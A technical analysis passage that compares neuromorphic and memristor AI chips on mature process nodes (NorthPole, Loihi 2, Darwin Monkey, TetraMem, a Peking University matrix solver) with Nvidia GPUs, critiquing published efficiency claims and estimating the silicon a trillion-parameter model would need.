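Seven of the ten chips are on mature nodes, so event-driven chips don't need EUV to work. Intel nevertheless moved Loihi 2 to Intel 4, a process that uses EUV. The reported chip area fell from about 60 mm² for the first Loihi to 31 mm², while the maximum number of neurons rose more than sevenfold. These gains are not all due to the newer process, because Intel also redesigned the cores and Loihi 2 lets the user trade memory per neuron against the number of neurons. Still, the move suggests that a team with access to a newer process saw a benefit in using it.

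### IBM's language-model test of NorthPole

NorthPole is a near-memory chip. Each of its 256 cores has 0.75 MB of memory, for a total of 192 MB, which the cores together read at 13 terabytes a second. Once a network's weights are loaded, the chip never has to fetch them from off-chip memory.

Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, tested the chip on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They gave each of the model's 14 layers its own card and split the output layer across two more, which filled one server with 16 cards. Only the small output of each layer travels from card to card. Every request had a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words) and an answer of the same length. NorthPole handled 28 requests at once. The team ran the same model on four Nvidia GPUs with various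 batch sizes, the batch being the number of requests served together. These are the results for single GPU cards, with NorthPole's throughput and power also given per card:

| Card | Node | Power (W) | Batch | Tokens/s | Latency (ms per token) | Tokens/s per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L4 | 5 nm | 72 | 1 | 108 | 9.26 | 1.50 |
| L4 | 5 nm | 72 | 64 | 1,381 | 46.34 | 19.18 |
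| L40S | 5 nm | 350 | 1 | 241 | 4.15 | 0.69 |
| L40S | 5 nm | 350 | 64 | 3,002 | 21.32 | 8.58 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 400 | 1 | 282 | 3.55 | 0.70 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 400 | 64 | 3,190 | 20.06 | 7.98 |
| H100 | 4 nm | 700 | 1 | 406 | 2.46 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 4 nm | 700 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| NorthPole | 12 nm | 42 | 28 | 1,772 | 0.99 | 42.19 |

The latency result is the most convincing. A NorthPole user waited less than a millisecond per token, compared with 2.46 ms for a user with an H100 to themselves. Spreading the model over two or four H100s did not reduce the GPU latency. NorthPole used 16 chips, but using 16 GPUs would not have had the same effect.

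IBM's headline figure, a 72.7-fold lead in energy efficiency, compares NorthPole serving 28 users with an H100 serving one, the setting in which a GPU is least efficient. When the H100 serves 16 users, NorthPole's lead falls to 8.8 times. Even that is probably too high, because the GPUs became more efficient with larger batches throughout the test and IBM lists no result for a single H100 with 64 users. NorthPole's lead over the L4, a low-power card, is 2.2 times when the L4 serves 64 users, although those users wait 46 ms per token.

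The systems also differed in numerical precision. All of them stored weights in 4 bits, but NorthPole used 4-bit activations (the values passed between layers) and the GPUs used 16-bit ones, because the team knew of no GPU software for the 4-bit version. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute NorthPole's performance mainly to memory bandwidth and only secondarily to precision. That is plausible for a single user, where reading the weights takes most of a GPU's time, but less so for 64 users. The model keeps a cache of earlier results for each user and reads it for every new token. If the GPUs kept this cache in 16 bits, 64 users at full length would need about 7.5 GB, compared with about 1.5 GB for the weights. A 4-bit cache would cut the combined traffic by more than 60%, enough to cancel a 2.2-fold lead if memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. The test therefore leaves open whether NorthPole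 beats the best GPU on energy when both serve many users at the same precision.

The power figures are also not directly comparable. The team measured NorthPole's power but used one fixed value per GPU at every batch size, which they acknowledge may understate the GPUs' efficiency. The error is probably largest for a single user, when much of the GPU is idle. The figures also leave out the servers' power. In IBM's later system, 84 NorthPole cards and their six servers drew 10.0 kW, or 119 W per card. GPUs need servers too, but a data centre would get less than 42 tokens per second per watt from NorthPole.

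That later system ran an 8-billion-parameter model for 28 users at 2.8 ms per token. DeBole and colleagues quantized the model with 8-bit activations, and after further training it averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original. Latency therefore stays low with twice the activation precision and a more capable model.

GPUs keep a clear lead in throughput per card. The H100 produced almost twice as many tokens per second as NorthPole from a chip of about the same area. NorthPole leads on IBM's measure of space efficiency because that measure divides throughput by the number of transistors, and NorthPole has just over a quarter as many as the H100. For a country short of fab capacity, throughput per square millimetre of silicon matters more than throughput per transistor.

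Kashif and colleagues use these results as evidence about event-driven computing, which they say FLOP counts don't capture. NorthPole is weak evidence for that claim because it multiplies matrices of ordinary integers, and IBM publishes the chip's rate of operations just as a GPU maker would. Kashif and colleagues also describe the GPUs' weights as 16-bit, but only the activations were. The test does support the narrower claim that a 12 nm chip with all its memory on board can answer faster than a 4 nm GPU.

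### Language models on Loihi 2

Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, ran a 370-million-parameter language model on 24 Loihi 2 chips. The model's weights take only three values, so the chip can replace most multiplications with additions and subtractions. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier text instead of a growing cache, which suits cores with small local memories. Loihi 2's messages can carry whole numbers as well as simple pulses, so the team did not have to convert the model into a classic spiking network.

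The Loihi 2 chips generated 41.5 tokens per second at 405 mJ per token. The main comparison was with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU module for robots and other devices, running two ordinary transformers of 400 and 500 million parameters for a single user. The Jetson generated 13 to 15 tokens per second at roughly 720 to 1,200 mJ per token. Loihi 2 was about three times as fast and used about half the energy or less per token.

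Samsung reportedly makes the Jetson's processor at 8 nm, an older process than Loihi 2's, so this result doesn't show how a brain-inspired chip on an older node would compare. The models also differed in quality. The one on Loihi 2 averaged 39.6% across six language benchmarks and did about as well as guessing on two of them, while the larger of the two on the Jetson averaged 51.1%. The team left out the layers that convert between words and the model's internal numbers. Including them would have brought the total to 31 chips.

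Abreu and colleagues also compare Loihi 2 with an H100. Running the same model for one user, the GPU produced 13 tokens per second and used about 10,000 mJ per token, 25 times as much as Loihi 2. That baseline looks too slow, because an H100 in IBM's test produced 406 tokens per second from a model eight times the size, at about 1,700 mJ per token. The GPU software for the three-valued model may have been inefficient. A GPU can process many tokens of a long prompt in parallel, and the H100 processed 16,000-token prompts 13 times as fast as Loihi 2 with a quarter of the energy.

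From measurements on one chip, Abreu and colleagues had estimated that the full model would run at 71 tokens per second and use 59 mJ per token. The real system, which splits the model across 24 chips, was 1.7 times slower and used almost seven times as much energy per token. While one chip works on a token, the other 23 are idle but still draw power. The team expects further optimisation to bring the energy close to the original estimate.

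The model also left most of the event-driven saving unused, because only about 10% of its activations were zero. Richter and colleagues retrained it to produce more zeros by adding a filter before each layer that silences small values. The share of operations the chip could skip rose to 80%, while the average benchmark score fell from 41.9 to 39.7. A milder setting skipped 70% and scored 41.2. They then projected the speed on Loihi 2 with the formula

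speed-up = 1 / (0.8 + 0.2c) × 1 / r

where r is the share of operations that remain and c is the share of values sent between chips that are not zero. With r = 0.20 and c = 0.67 the speed-up is 5.4, which would mean 224 tokens per second at 75 mJ each. Nearly all of it comes from r, the same ratio as in the worked example.

These numbers are projections from the earlier measurements. The abstract's figure of 37 times the throughput of a small GPU applies only to reading 500-token prompts, where the Jetson did worst. The projected throughput is 6 times the Jetson's for 8,000-token prompts and about 15 times for generating text.

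### Darwin Monkey

Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University built from its Darwin3 chips, is the largest system made from mature-node chips, but its performance is harder to assess than its size. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports 960 chips, more than 2 billion spiking neurons and more than 100 billion synapses. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* puts its power at 2,000 watts. The previous record-holder, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips.

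Those figures measure Darwin Monkey's size and power. They can't show whether it outperforms a GPU without the time and energy each takes to complete a defined task and the accuracy each reaches. Its synapses also can't be treated as equivalent to a language model's parameters, because a network's connections are useful only after suitable training.

The two machines give a rough idea of how much a newer manufacturing process helps. Both hold a little over 100 million synapses per chip, but Loihi 2 has a reported area of 31 mm², while Darwin3's is reportedly more than 300 mm². If the two teams count synapses the same way, Loihi 2, which is made on the newer process, fits as many into about a tenth of the silicon, though design differences account for some of that.

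### What a newer node would add

Older image-recognition tests of NorthPole help separate the effects of design and manufacturing process, because they include a GPU of the same process generation. Hettinga, in *IBM’s new chip architecture points to faster, more energy-efficient AI*, reports that NorthPole was 25 times as energy-efficient as common 12 nm GPUs on the ResNet-50 benchmark. NAND Research (2023) gives the same factor against Nvidia's V100 and a factor of about five against the 4 nm H100. NorthPole's design therefore made it 25 times as efficient at equal nodes on that task, and Nvidia reduced that lead by a factor of about five through newer processes and its own design changes.

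A NorthPole made at 4 nm would presumably recover part of that factor of five, though probably not all of it, and beat the H100 by more than the 12 nm chip does. Some of Nvidia's gain came from design, and on-chip memory, which NorthPole depends on, has shrunk more slowly than logic on recent processes. Still, for digital chips, the evidence favours the view that leading-edge processes will keep their advantage.

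For image recognition and for language models of a few billion parameters, the 12 nm NorthPole already beats newer GPUs on latency, and on energy when the GPU has few users. It has lower throughput per card, and IBM designed it for inference, so it can't be used to train a large model. Developers who need quick responses from small models could use such a chip regardless of what their rivals can build at 4 nm.

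However, NorthPole is made on a 12 nm process, which the US equipment rules target. At 28 nm, the same design would still have short wires but much less memory on each chip. The model would then have to be split across more chips, which on Loihi 2 eliminated most of the energy saving measured on a single chip.

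## How memristor arrays compute and how accurate they are

Unlike NorthPole and Loihi 2, a memristor array does not have to read its weights out of memory, but its arithmetic is only approximate. How much accuracy it loses depends on the devices, the task and the surrounding circuits.

### Multiplying with currents

When a memristor connects two wires, Ohm's law gives the current through it as I = G × V, where G is the memristor's conductance and V is the voltage between the wires. The memristor therefore multiplies a stored number, G, by an input, V. A wire that collects current from several memristors adds up their products, because the current leaving a junction equals the sum of the currents entering it (Kirchhoff's current law).

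In a crossbar, the inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, and each column collects current from one device per row. The current from column j is

I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

where V_i is the voltage on row i and G_ij is the conductance of the device that joins row i to column j. All the columns deliver their sums at the same time, so a 256 × 256 array does 65,536 multiplications in one step.

A 2 × 2 crossbar shows the arithmetic. Conductance is in microsiemens (µS), and multiplying it by volts gives microamps (µA).

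| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1, at 0.2 V | 10 µS | 20 µS |
| Row 2, at 0.1 V | 30 µS | 5 µS |

I_1 = 10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5.0 µA

I_2 = 20 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.5 µA

Now suppose the 10 µS device is really at 10.5 µS, an error of 5%. I_1 rises to 5.1 µA, which is only 2% too high because the other device still contributes the correct 3 µA. If every device were 5% too high, every output would also be 5% too high, and the chip could correct this by rescaling. If the devices' errors are instead independent and typically 5%, the typical error in I_1 is 3.6%. This percentage would fall as the array gained rows, because independent errors partly cancel.

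Negative weights make errors larger relative to the answer. Nearly all neural networks have negative weights, but a conductance can't be negative, so designers usually store a signed weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. If column 2 holds the negative parts, the answer is I_1 − I_2 = 0.5 µA, and the single 5% error raises it to 0.6 µA, which is 20% too high. With independent 5% errors in all four devices, the typical error is 0.27 µA, more than half the answer.

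This happens to outputs close to zero whatever the size of the array. Over many random signed weights, if one device of each pair stays near zero, the error settles at about 5% of a typical output and does not fall as rows are added. This error corresponds to about 4.3 bits of precision, the base-2 logarithm of 1/0.05.

### Sources of error

Errors first enter during programming. Two memristors on the same wafer respond differently to the same pulse. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) also describes the switching as nonlinear and asymmetric, so a pulse's effect depends on the device's present state, and lowering the conductance does not simply reverse raising it.

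A correctly programmed device's conductance can still drift over time, a well-known problem with phase-change memory. If all the devices lost the same fraction of their conductance, rescaling the outputs would correct the error. When they lose different fractions, the operator has to recalibrate the array or retrain the network.

Wires also add error, because their resistance reduces the voltage that reaches devices far from the source. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate a resistance of about 1.73 ohms between neighbouring cells on their 40 nm chips (*Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*). If every device on a line were set to 35 µS, the highest conductance they used, and the voltage source were at one end, the last device would get about 3% less than the full voltage on a line of 32 devices and about 35% less on a line of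 128. The loss grows this quickly because each extra device lengthens the wire and draws more current through it. Real matrices contain many low conductances, so the loss is usually smaller, but it still discourages very large arrays.

Noise changes with every reading, so the chip can't measure it once and subtract it. Averaging four readings halves the noise but takes about four times as much time and energy.

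Memristors also wear out with repeated writing, and each write uses energy. These arrays therefore suit a network whose weights stay fixed for months much better than one whose weights keep changing. Ulmann and colleagues make the same point about loading different layers or models into one array in turn.

### Programming, slicing and retraining

The usual remedy for programming spread is write-and-verify. The chip sends a pulse, reads the device's conductance, and sends more pulses to raise or lower it until it is close enough to the target. Zuo and colleagues used this method to set devices to eight levels (3 bits) between 0.5 and 35 µS, and all 400 cells they tested reached the intended level. *Analog neural network–based wireless receiver* describes a memristor chip with about 255 levels between 2.55 and 650 µS, or nearly 8 bits per device. Finer levels take more programming effort and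 tolerate less drift and noise.

A pair of memristors can represent a signed weight as the difference between their levels. With eight levels in each, the pair covers every whole number from −7 to +7, but the array needs twice as many memristors. Another method needs only one extra row and column. It adds a constant to the whole matrix so that every entry becomes positive, then subtracts the constant's effect.

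When one device can't hold enough bits, the designer can split each number across several arrays, which is called bit-slicing. For example, 43 is 5 × 8 + 3, so 3-bit devices can store it as a 5 in one array and a 3 in another. Digital circuits then multiply the first array's result by 8 and add the second's. Each array only has to be accurate to the nearest whole level, so the chip can round away small analog errors and get an exact answer.

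Memristor arrays need many low-precision passes to compute an exact product. In one test, Zuo and colleagues multiplied a 4 × 4 matrix of 12-bit numbers by 12-bit vectors, cutting the matrix into four slices and feeding in the vectors one bit at a time. Three exact products took 288 passes, or 96 each, and all 1,152 numbers the arrays output were correct. A single perfect analog array with the same precision would have needed only one pass per product, so slicing loses much of the saving expected from analog arithmetic.

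Neural networks tolerate some error, so another option is to train the network to work despite it. Ulmann and colleagues write that a model should be trained, or at least fine-tuned, on the specific hardware that will run it, because no two chips have the same faults. The weights are then less useful on any other chip. This makes mass production harder, because a maker of analog chips may have to adjust each device separately instead of copying one file of weights to a million devices, as a maker of digital chips does.

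Tsinghua University built a memristor chip that learns on board. *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics* reports that learning raised the chip's accuracy on test images of handwritten digits from 8.4% to 92.3% and used 35 times less energy than a system based on a digital accelerator. Tsinghua University's *China makes breakthrough in system-integrated memristor computing-in-memory chips* gives a matching figure for energy use, 3% of that of a specialised digital system. The accuracy is modest, because small conventional networks exceed 98% on the same digits.

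Training a large model this way is much harder. Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how much each weight contributed to the final error, which requires accurate intermediate values. Device mismatches distort those values, and computing them digitally requires converters between every pair of layers. Ulmann and colleagues discuss an alternative, equilibrium propagation, in which the circuit settles twice, first freely and then with its outputs nudged towards the right answer. The difference between the voltages across each device in the two states shows how to change its weight. No error signal has to travel back through the network, and device mismatches affect both states alike.

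### Why converters cost so much

An array takes in voltages and gives out currents, while the rest of the chip works in binary. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) therefore sets the voltage on each row, an amplifier turns each column's current into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns that voltage into a number. Ulmann and colleagues describe an "ADC wall" in networks with many layers, where conversion can take more energy and area than the analog computation. Zuo and colleagues find that ADCs dominate the area of their system.

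Each added bit doubles the number of levels an ADC has to tell apart. With 3-bit weights and inputs of 0 or 1, a column with eight rows can produce any sum from 0 to 56, and telling all of them apart takes 6 bits. A column with 256 rows can reach 1,792, which takes 11 bits. The designer can use a higher-resolution converter, switch on a few rows at a time and add the partial sums digitally, or accept some rounding.

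Larger arrays need fewer conversions per multiplication, because one reading from a 256-row column covers 256 multiplications, compared with 32 for a 32-row column. But they also lose more voltage along their wires, and slicing multiplies the number of readings.

Some published results omit part of this overhead because the converters are not on the chip. *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks* lists a 180 nm prototype with 13-bit ADCs on the chip and a 130 nm prototype with 8-bit ADCs off the chip. An energy figure for the 130 nm chip alone would leave out much of the system.

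Keeping the signals analog from layer to layer would avoid most conversions, but each layer would then pass its errors on to the next, with no digital stage in between to round them off. Ulmann and colleagues are more optimistic about solving matrix equations, for which they expect ADCs of 4 to 8 bits to be enough. One of them, Zhong Sun of Peking University, also worked on Zuo and colleagues' solver, so he is partly assessing his own approach.

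### The SK hynix and TetraMem chip

SK hynix, the Californian start-up TetraMem and the University of Southern California ran the most complete recent test on a mature node, published in *Advanced Intelligent Systems* as "A Memristor-based In-Memory Computing SoC with Efficient Depthwise Convolution". The chip uses a 65 nm process, with the memristors on top of the transistors, and integrates the arrays, the converters and a small ordinary processor.

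According to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, the chip has ten computing units. Nine of them each contain a 256 × 256 crossbar, 256 8-bit DACs and 256 8-bit ADCs. The tenth handles depthwise convolution, an operation in small neural networks for images that applies a separate filter to each channel of an image.

Depthwise convolution wastes most of an ordinary crossbar. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights and needs nine inputs of its own, so 28 filters need 252 rows and 28 columns. Each column uses nine of its 252 cells, and the other 243 must hold zeros. TetraMem ran the selection lines diagonally in a zig-zag, so one line switches on the nine relevant cells in each of the 28 columns. Other lines can use all the remaining cells for other filters.

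The team tested the chip on Visual Wake Words, in which a network decides whether a photograph contains a person. They used a cut-down version of MobileNet, a small image classifier, with about 36,000 parameters. On the chip, it classified 80.36% of the images correctly, where guessing would get about half right. The same network had the same accuracy in software with 4-bit weights, so the chip's analog errors did not reduce accuracy beyond any loss from using 4-bit weights. This comparison doesn't measure how large that loss was.

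Each memristor held its value to only slightly better than 2 bits, so the team reached 4 bits by programming two subarrays for each set of weights, with the second compensating for errors in the first. *Multi-diseases detection with memristive system on chip* (2024) reports that TetraMem's MX100, a 65 nm chip with the same layout of ten units, has 8-bit memristors. The gap may come from different devices, since SK hynix made the memristors for the joint chip. It may also come from different definitions, because the number of levels a device can show in a careful test is not the same as the accuracy of thousands of devices in use.

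The chip's energy efficiency is good for a 65 nm process. Each unit reaches at most 0.254 trillion operations per second (TOPS), with an efficiency of 21.3 TOPS per watt at 100 MHz and 11.9 at 400 MHz. The team claims the chip is about ten times as efficient as the A100 on 8-bit work. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 TOPS for 8-bit numbers and 400 watts, or about 1.6 TOPS per watt, so the claim fits the 100 MHz figure, but the lead at 400 MHz is closer to eightfold. The A100's rated speed doubles with 4-bit numbers, which would halve both leads. The 4-bit comparison is arguably fairer because the memristor chip's weights are accurate to 4 bits, though the chip also takes 8-bit inputs.

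Tom's Hardware considers the claims largely unsubstantiated because the test used only six of the ten units, and the paper gives no speed for the whole chip on a real network. Ten units at full speed would reach 2.54 TOPS, a sixteenth of what Microsoft requires for laptops it sells as AI PCs. Matching the A100's 8-bit rating would take about 250 such chips.

At the 65 nm chip's peak speed of 0.254 TOPS, an array completes one full pass about every 516 nanoseconds, if a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. The analog multiplication that Zuo and colleagues measured settled in about 60 nanoseconds. The devices differ, but conversion and data handling probably take up most of each pass on the 65 nm chip.

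### Peking University's matrix-equation solver

Slicing makes multiplication exact because the partial products add up to the full product. Solving the equation Ax = b for x, where A is a known matrix and b a known vector, is harder because the solutions for separate slices of A don't add up to the solution for A.

An analog circuit can still find a rough answer in one step. Amplifiers feed a crossbar's outputs back into it, and the voltages shift until the crossbar's currents cancel the currents that represent b. The voltages then equal x. In one of the 4 × 4 tests by Zuo and colleagues, this answer was off by an average of 18.6%, a precision of about 2.4 bits.

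Their solver corrects the rough answer repeatedly. It starts with x = 0 and a residual r = b, the part of b that x does not yet account for, and then repeats three steps:

1. Δx = A₀⁻¹ r (the analog circuit solves roughly for a correction, using A₀, the coarsest 3-bit slice of A)
2. x ← x + Δx (the solver adds the correction to the answer)
3. r ← r − A Δx (a bit-sliced multiplication with all the slices of A updates the residual)

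An example with single numbers shows why this works. Take 4.3x = 10, whose solution is 2.3256, and suppose the rough solver can only divide by 4. The first correction is 10/4 = 2.5, which leaves a residual of 10 − 4.3 × 2.5 = −0.75. The second is −0.75/4 = −0.1875, which brings x to 2.3125 and the residual to 0.056. The third brings x to 2.3266. Each round cuts the residual by a factor of about 13. The rough solver only has to reduce the error each round, because the exact multiplication in step 3 is what limits the precision of the final answer.

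The method fails if the rough matrix A₀ is too far from the true matrix A. The spectral radius of I − AA₀⁻¹ has to be below 1, which guarantees that the residual shrinks over repeated rounds. The method is slower for matrices that strongly amplify small errors.

In the experiments, the solver gained about 3 bits per round and reached 24-bit precision on a 4 × 4 matrix after nine rounds, comparable to the 32-bit floating-point format common in scientific computing. The team also inverted a 16 × 16 matrix by breaking the problem into 4 × 4 blocks, with errors of around one part in ten million after ten rounds. This took 16 separate solutions, one for each column of the inverse. On a signal-detection task for a mobile base station with 128 antennas and eight users, the solver matched the error rate of a 32-bit digital processor after three rounds.

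The hardware was a laboratory set-up. One 40 nm chip with a million memory cells did the exact multiplications. The rough solver was an 8 × 8 array on a circuit board with separate amplifiers and converters. A personal computer controlled both the chip and the solver.

#### The comparison with the H100

Peking University (2025) reported that, with future improvements, the device could run 1,000 times faster than top digital processors such as the H100. Zuo and colleagues calculated the figure in their paper by using measured circuit times and power in a model of arrays they had not built, and they compared the result with a single H100 core. The server version of the H100 has 16,896 cores. If speed grows in proportion to the number of cores, as Zuo and colleagues assume, a device 1,000 times faster than one core would run at about 6% of the speed of the whole GPU.

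Normalising by core has some justification, since a designer could also put many solvers on one chip, though the number that would fit depends on their area, most of which the ADCs take up. The thousandfold figure also depends on both larger arrays and faster amplifiers. With the measured circuit times and 32 × 32 blocks, the model gives about 10 times the speed of one core on a 128 × 128 matrix and 3 to 5 times the energy efficiency of the digital processors. The energy figure is more useful than the speed figure because the normalisation does not affect it.

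The counting method also favors the analog solver. The model sets the solver's operation count to the number a digital processor would need to solve the equation from scratch, which grows with the cube of the matrix size. But when a digital processor solves the equation for many vectors with the same matrix, it can do most of that work once and reuse the result.

Running a trained neural network doesn't normally involve solving matrix equations. The solver could help with second-order training, which uses both the slope and the curvature of the error to choose each change to the weights. Most large models are trained without second-order methods, and those that use them would still need a conventional processor for the rest of the training.

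#### The AX100

Anatrix has turned the Peking University research into a product within about a year. The Global Times, citing a Chinese newspaper, reports that its AX100 chip completed tape-out (sending a finished design to a fab for its first run) in October 2026. The company calls it the first fully integrated analog chip to solve matrix equations in a single step, and says the chip solved one in under 100 nanoseconds.

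If so, Anatrix has overcome one obstacle that Zuo and colleagues named, which was putting the feedback circuit, with its fixed wiring and large currents, on a chip. The laboratory circuit already settled in about 120 nanoseconds, so speed was not the main difficulty. The precision came from the repeated rounds that followed. The time for a single step is hard to interpret without the size of the matrix and the precision of the answer, and the Global Times gives neither.

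Anatrix also claims that its method cut the computation needed to update the parameters of two AI models by 92% and 56%. The difference suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the model. The savings may also apply to only one stage of training. If updates made up a fifth of the total computation, a 92% cut would lower the total by 18%. Independent measurements would have to confirm all of these company claims before they counted as evidence about mature-node chips in general.

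### A phase-change chip for modelling the brain's surface

"A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors", published in *Science* in July 2026, describes a 40 nm chip from Peking University and the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology. A neural dynamical system combines a neural network with a differential equation. The network predicts how fast something is changing, and a solver adds up the changes in small steps. Maier (2026) explains in *Turning a Flaw into Feature* that this produces the smooth deformations needed to reconstruct the folded surface of the brain without tearing holes in it.

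Large steps make the answer unstable and small ones take too long, so a digital solver tries a step, estimates the error, adjusts the size and tries again. The new chip instead stores the step size as a device's conductance and uses the drift in that conductance to carry out the search. According to 刁 (2026), in *较GPU提速高达478.18倍，首款毫秒级神经动力学芯片问世*, the drift is predictable within a certain window of time. Other phase-change arrays on the chip store the network's weights and do its multiplications.

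SciTechDaily's *Scientists Develop a Groundbreaking Chip That Operates at Brain-Like Speed* gives the arrays' area as 0.28 square millimetres and their clock speed as 50 MHz. The chip completes an iteration in 2.12 milliseconds. The researchers report that it ran 3.8 to 36 times faster than specialised digital chips and used 12 to 25 times less power. It reconstructed the brain's surface 50 to 478 times faster than an A100. They also report that the reconstructed surfaces were closed and smooth and scored well on two measures of distance from the correct surface, so the chip did not gain its speed by being less accurate.

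Headlines used the top of the range, including that of Chik (2026), *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*. The lower end is still a large lead, but the GPU probably used little of its capacity during the test. At 50 MHz, the new chip's 2.12 milliseconds is 106,000 clock cycles. Even on the generous assumption that its arrays contain five million cells and use all of them in every cycle, an A100 at its full rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second would finish the same arithmetic in about 3.4 milliseconds. If the A100 took 50 times as long as the new chip, or more than 100 milliseconds, it ran at a few percent of its capacity or less. This is because each step has to wait for the last one, and GPUs handle long chains of small, dependent steps badly.

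Language models mostly perform large multiplications, which use much more of a GPU's capacity than surface reconstruction does. They have no step size to search for, so the chip's most original feature would not help. They also need far more weights than these arrays hold. In a language model, a small error in one layer passes through dozens of others, whereas the solver in surface reconstruction checks its error as it goes. A current GPU would also narrow the chip's lead. The *Science* result is good evidence that a 40 nm memristor chip can beat a GPU on a task that suits it, and designers may find more such tasks. But it does not show how the chip would perform on the work for which governments restrict GPUs.

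### What finer lithography improves

Most memristor cells contain a transistor, which selects the device and supplies the current to program it. A finer process can shrink the transistor and fit more cells into a square millimetre, as long as the smaller transistor can still supply enough current. Passive arrays, which have no transistors in their cells, pack memristors most densely, but *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks* describes them as still immature.

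The circuits around the array gain more. Control logic, buffers and the processor that schedules the work benefit fully because they are ordinary digital circuits. The converters benefit only partly, because their digital sections shrink but their analog sections depend on well-matched components, and matching usually gets worse as components get smaller. Lower supply voltages also leave less room between signal levels.

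Phase-change devices still drift with finer lithography, and conducting filaments still form differently each time. A smaller device may vary more because fewer atoms determine its conductance. Narrower wires have more resistance, so more voltage is lost along a row. Better materials, write-and-verify and slicing address these errors, and all three are available on a 40 or 65 nm process.

A memristor chip would still gain something from a leading-edge fab, because converters and digital circuits use much of its area and energy. TetraMem has since moved to a 22 nm process, which is newer than 65 nm but still mature.

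## How much silicon a large model would need on older nodes

TetraMem completed the design of its newest in-memory chip, the MLX300, in October 2026. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) gives the chip's capacity as up to 64 million 4-bit weights and its efficiency as 50 to 80 TOPS per watt. These are company targets for a chip that had only just gone to the fab. If it meets the capacity target, a large language model with a trillion parameters would fill about 15,600 chips.

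A trillion parameters is within the range for high-end language models, which the University of Illinois' *AI hardware* puts at 400 billion to 4 trillion as of March 2026. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB).

### Why capacity matters

A GPU streams the weights from HBM, and seven H100s, with 80 GB each, can hold the whole model. A chip that computes where the weights are stored has to hold every weight it uses. If the model doesn't fit on one chip, it needs more chips, because loading the layers in turn from outside would bring back the data transfers the design is meant to avoid.

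Many large models make this worse because they are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights ("experts") and each token passes through only a few. A GPU can leave the unused experts in HBM, which is cheap compared with processor silicon, but NorthPole has to keep them on the processors themselves. DeBole and colleagues plan to spread OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model over 440 cards, 396 of which would hold experts.

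Text generation also needs memory that the chip can rewrite constantly, because the model adds to its cache with every token. Memristors wear out too quickly for that. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) instead uses gain cells, which store a charge and are easy to rewrite. A memristor chip for language models would therefore need a second kind of memory, and the amount grows with the number of users and the length of their texts. NorthPole stores both the model's weights and the cache in the same on-chip memory. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it has room for 28 users with 2,048 tokens each or 14 users with 4,096. If a single user could use the whole cache, they would have room for about 57,000 tokens.

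In return, such chips may need no HBM. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, counts HBM among the main supply chokepoints, and the United States also restricts it. A country with plenty of mature fabs but little HBM might accept using silicon very inefficiently to avoid needing HBM.

### From chips to wafers

At 192 MB per card, 500 GB of weights would fill about 2,600 NorthPole cards. In practice the weights never fill the memory, so the model would need more cards than that. The first two columns below come from DeBole and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from those two.

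| Model size | NorthPole cards | Share of memory holding weights | Cards per trillion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 16 | 49% | 5,300 |
| 8 billion | 84 | 25% | 10,500 |
| 20 billion | 104 | 50% | 5,200 |
| 120 billion | 440 | 71% | 3,700 |

Caches and intermediate results take some of the remaining space, and some probably goes unused where a layer doesn't divide evenly between cards. The 120-billion-parameter model is the closest in size to a trillion, so 3,700 cards is a better estimate than 2,600.

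The best candidate for a memristor chip of known size is HERMES, a phase-change chip that IBM reported in 2023. *Resistive Switching Devices for Neuromorphic Computing* lists it as having about 16 million devices. HERMES uses four devices per weight, so it holds about 4.2 million weights, and a model with a trillion weights would need about 238,000 chips. Its die is reportedly 144 mm², on a 14 nm process.

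A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is

N = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The second term subtracts the dies lost at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and NorthPole's 800 mm² die, N is about 64. For HERMES it is about 435. The MLX300's row below assumes a die of 100 mm², which is a guess.

| Chip | Node | Chips per trillion weights | Wafers, with no defects |
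| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLX300, as claimed | 12 nm | 15,600 | 24 |
| NorthPole, memory full of weights | 12 nm | 2,600 | 41 |
| NorthPole, as in the 120-billion-parameter plan | 12 nm | 3,700 | 57 |
| HERMES | 14 nm | 238,000 | 550 |

Eight H100s, the usual number in one server, take up about an eighth of a wafer, not counting the wafers for their HBM. Holding the model on NorthPole chips takes more than 400 times as much processor silicon, though together those chips also have far more computing power than the eight GPUs.

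HERMES needs so much silicon mostly because of the circuits around the memory. The chip uses about 34 square micrometres (µm²) per weight. At 40 nm, a resistive cell with its transistor could plausibly take 0.2 µm². If each weight used two such cells, the cells for a trillion weights would fit on six wafers. Converters, wiring and digital logic take up most of the rest, and HERMES also has unusually large cells. Sharing each converter among more cells could fit more weights on a wafer, but the chip would be slower.

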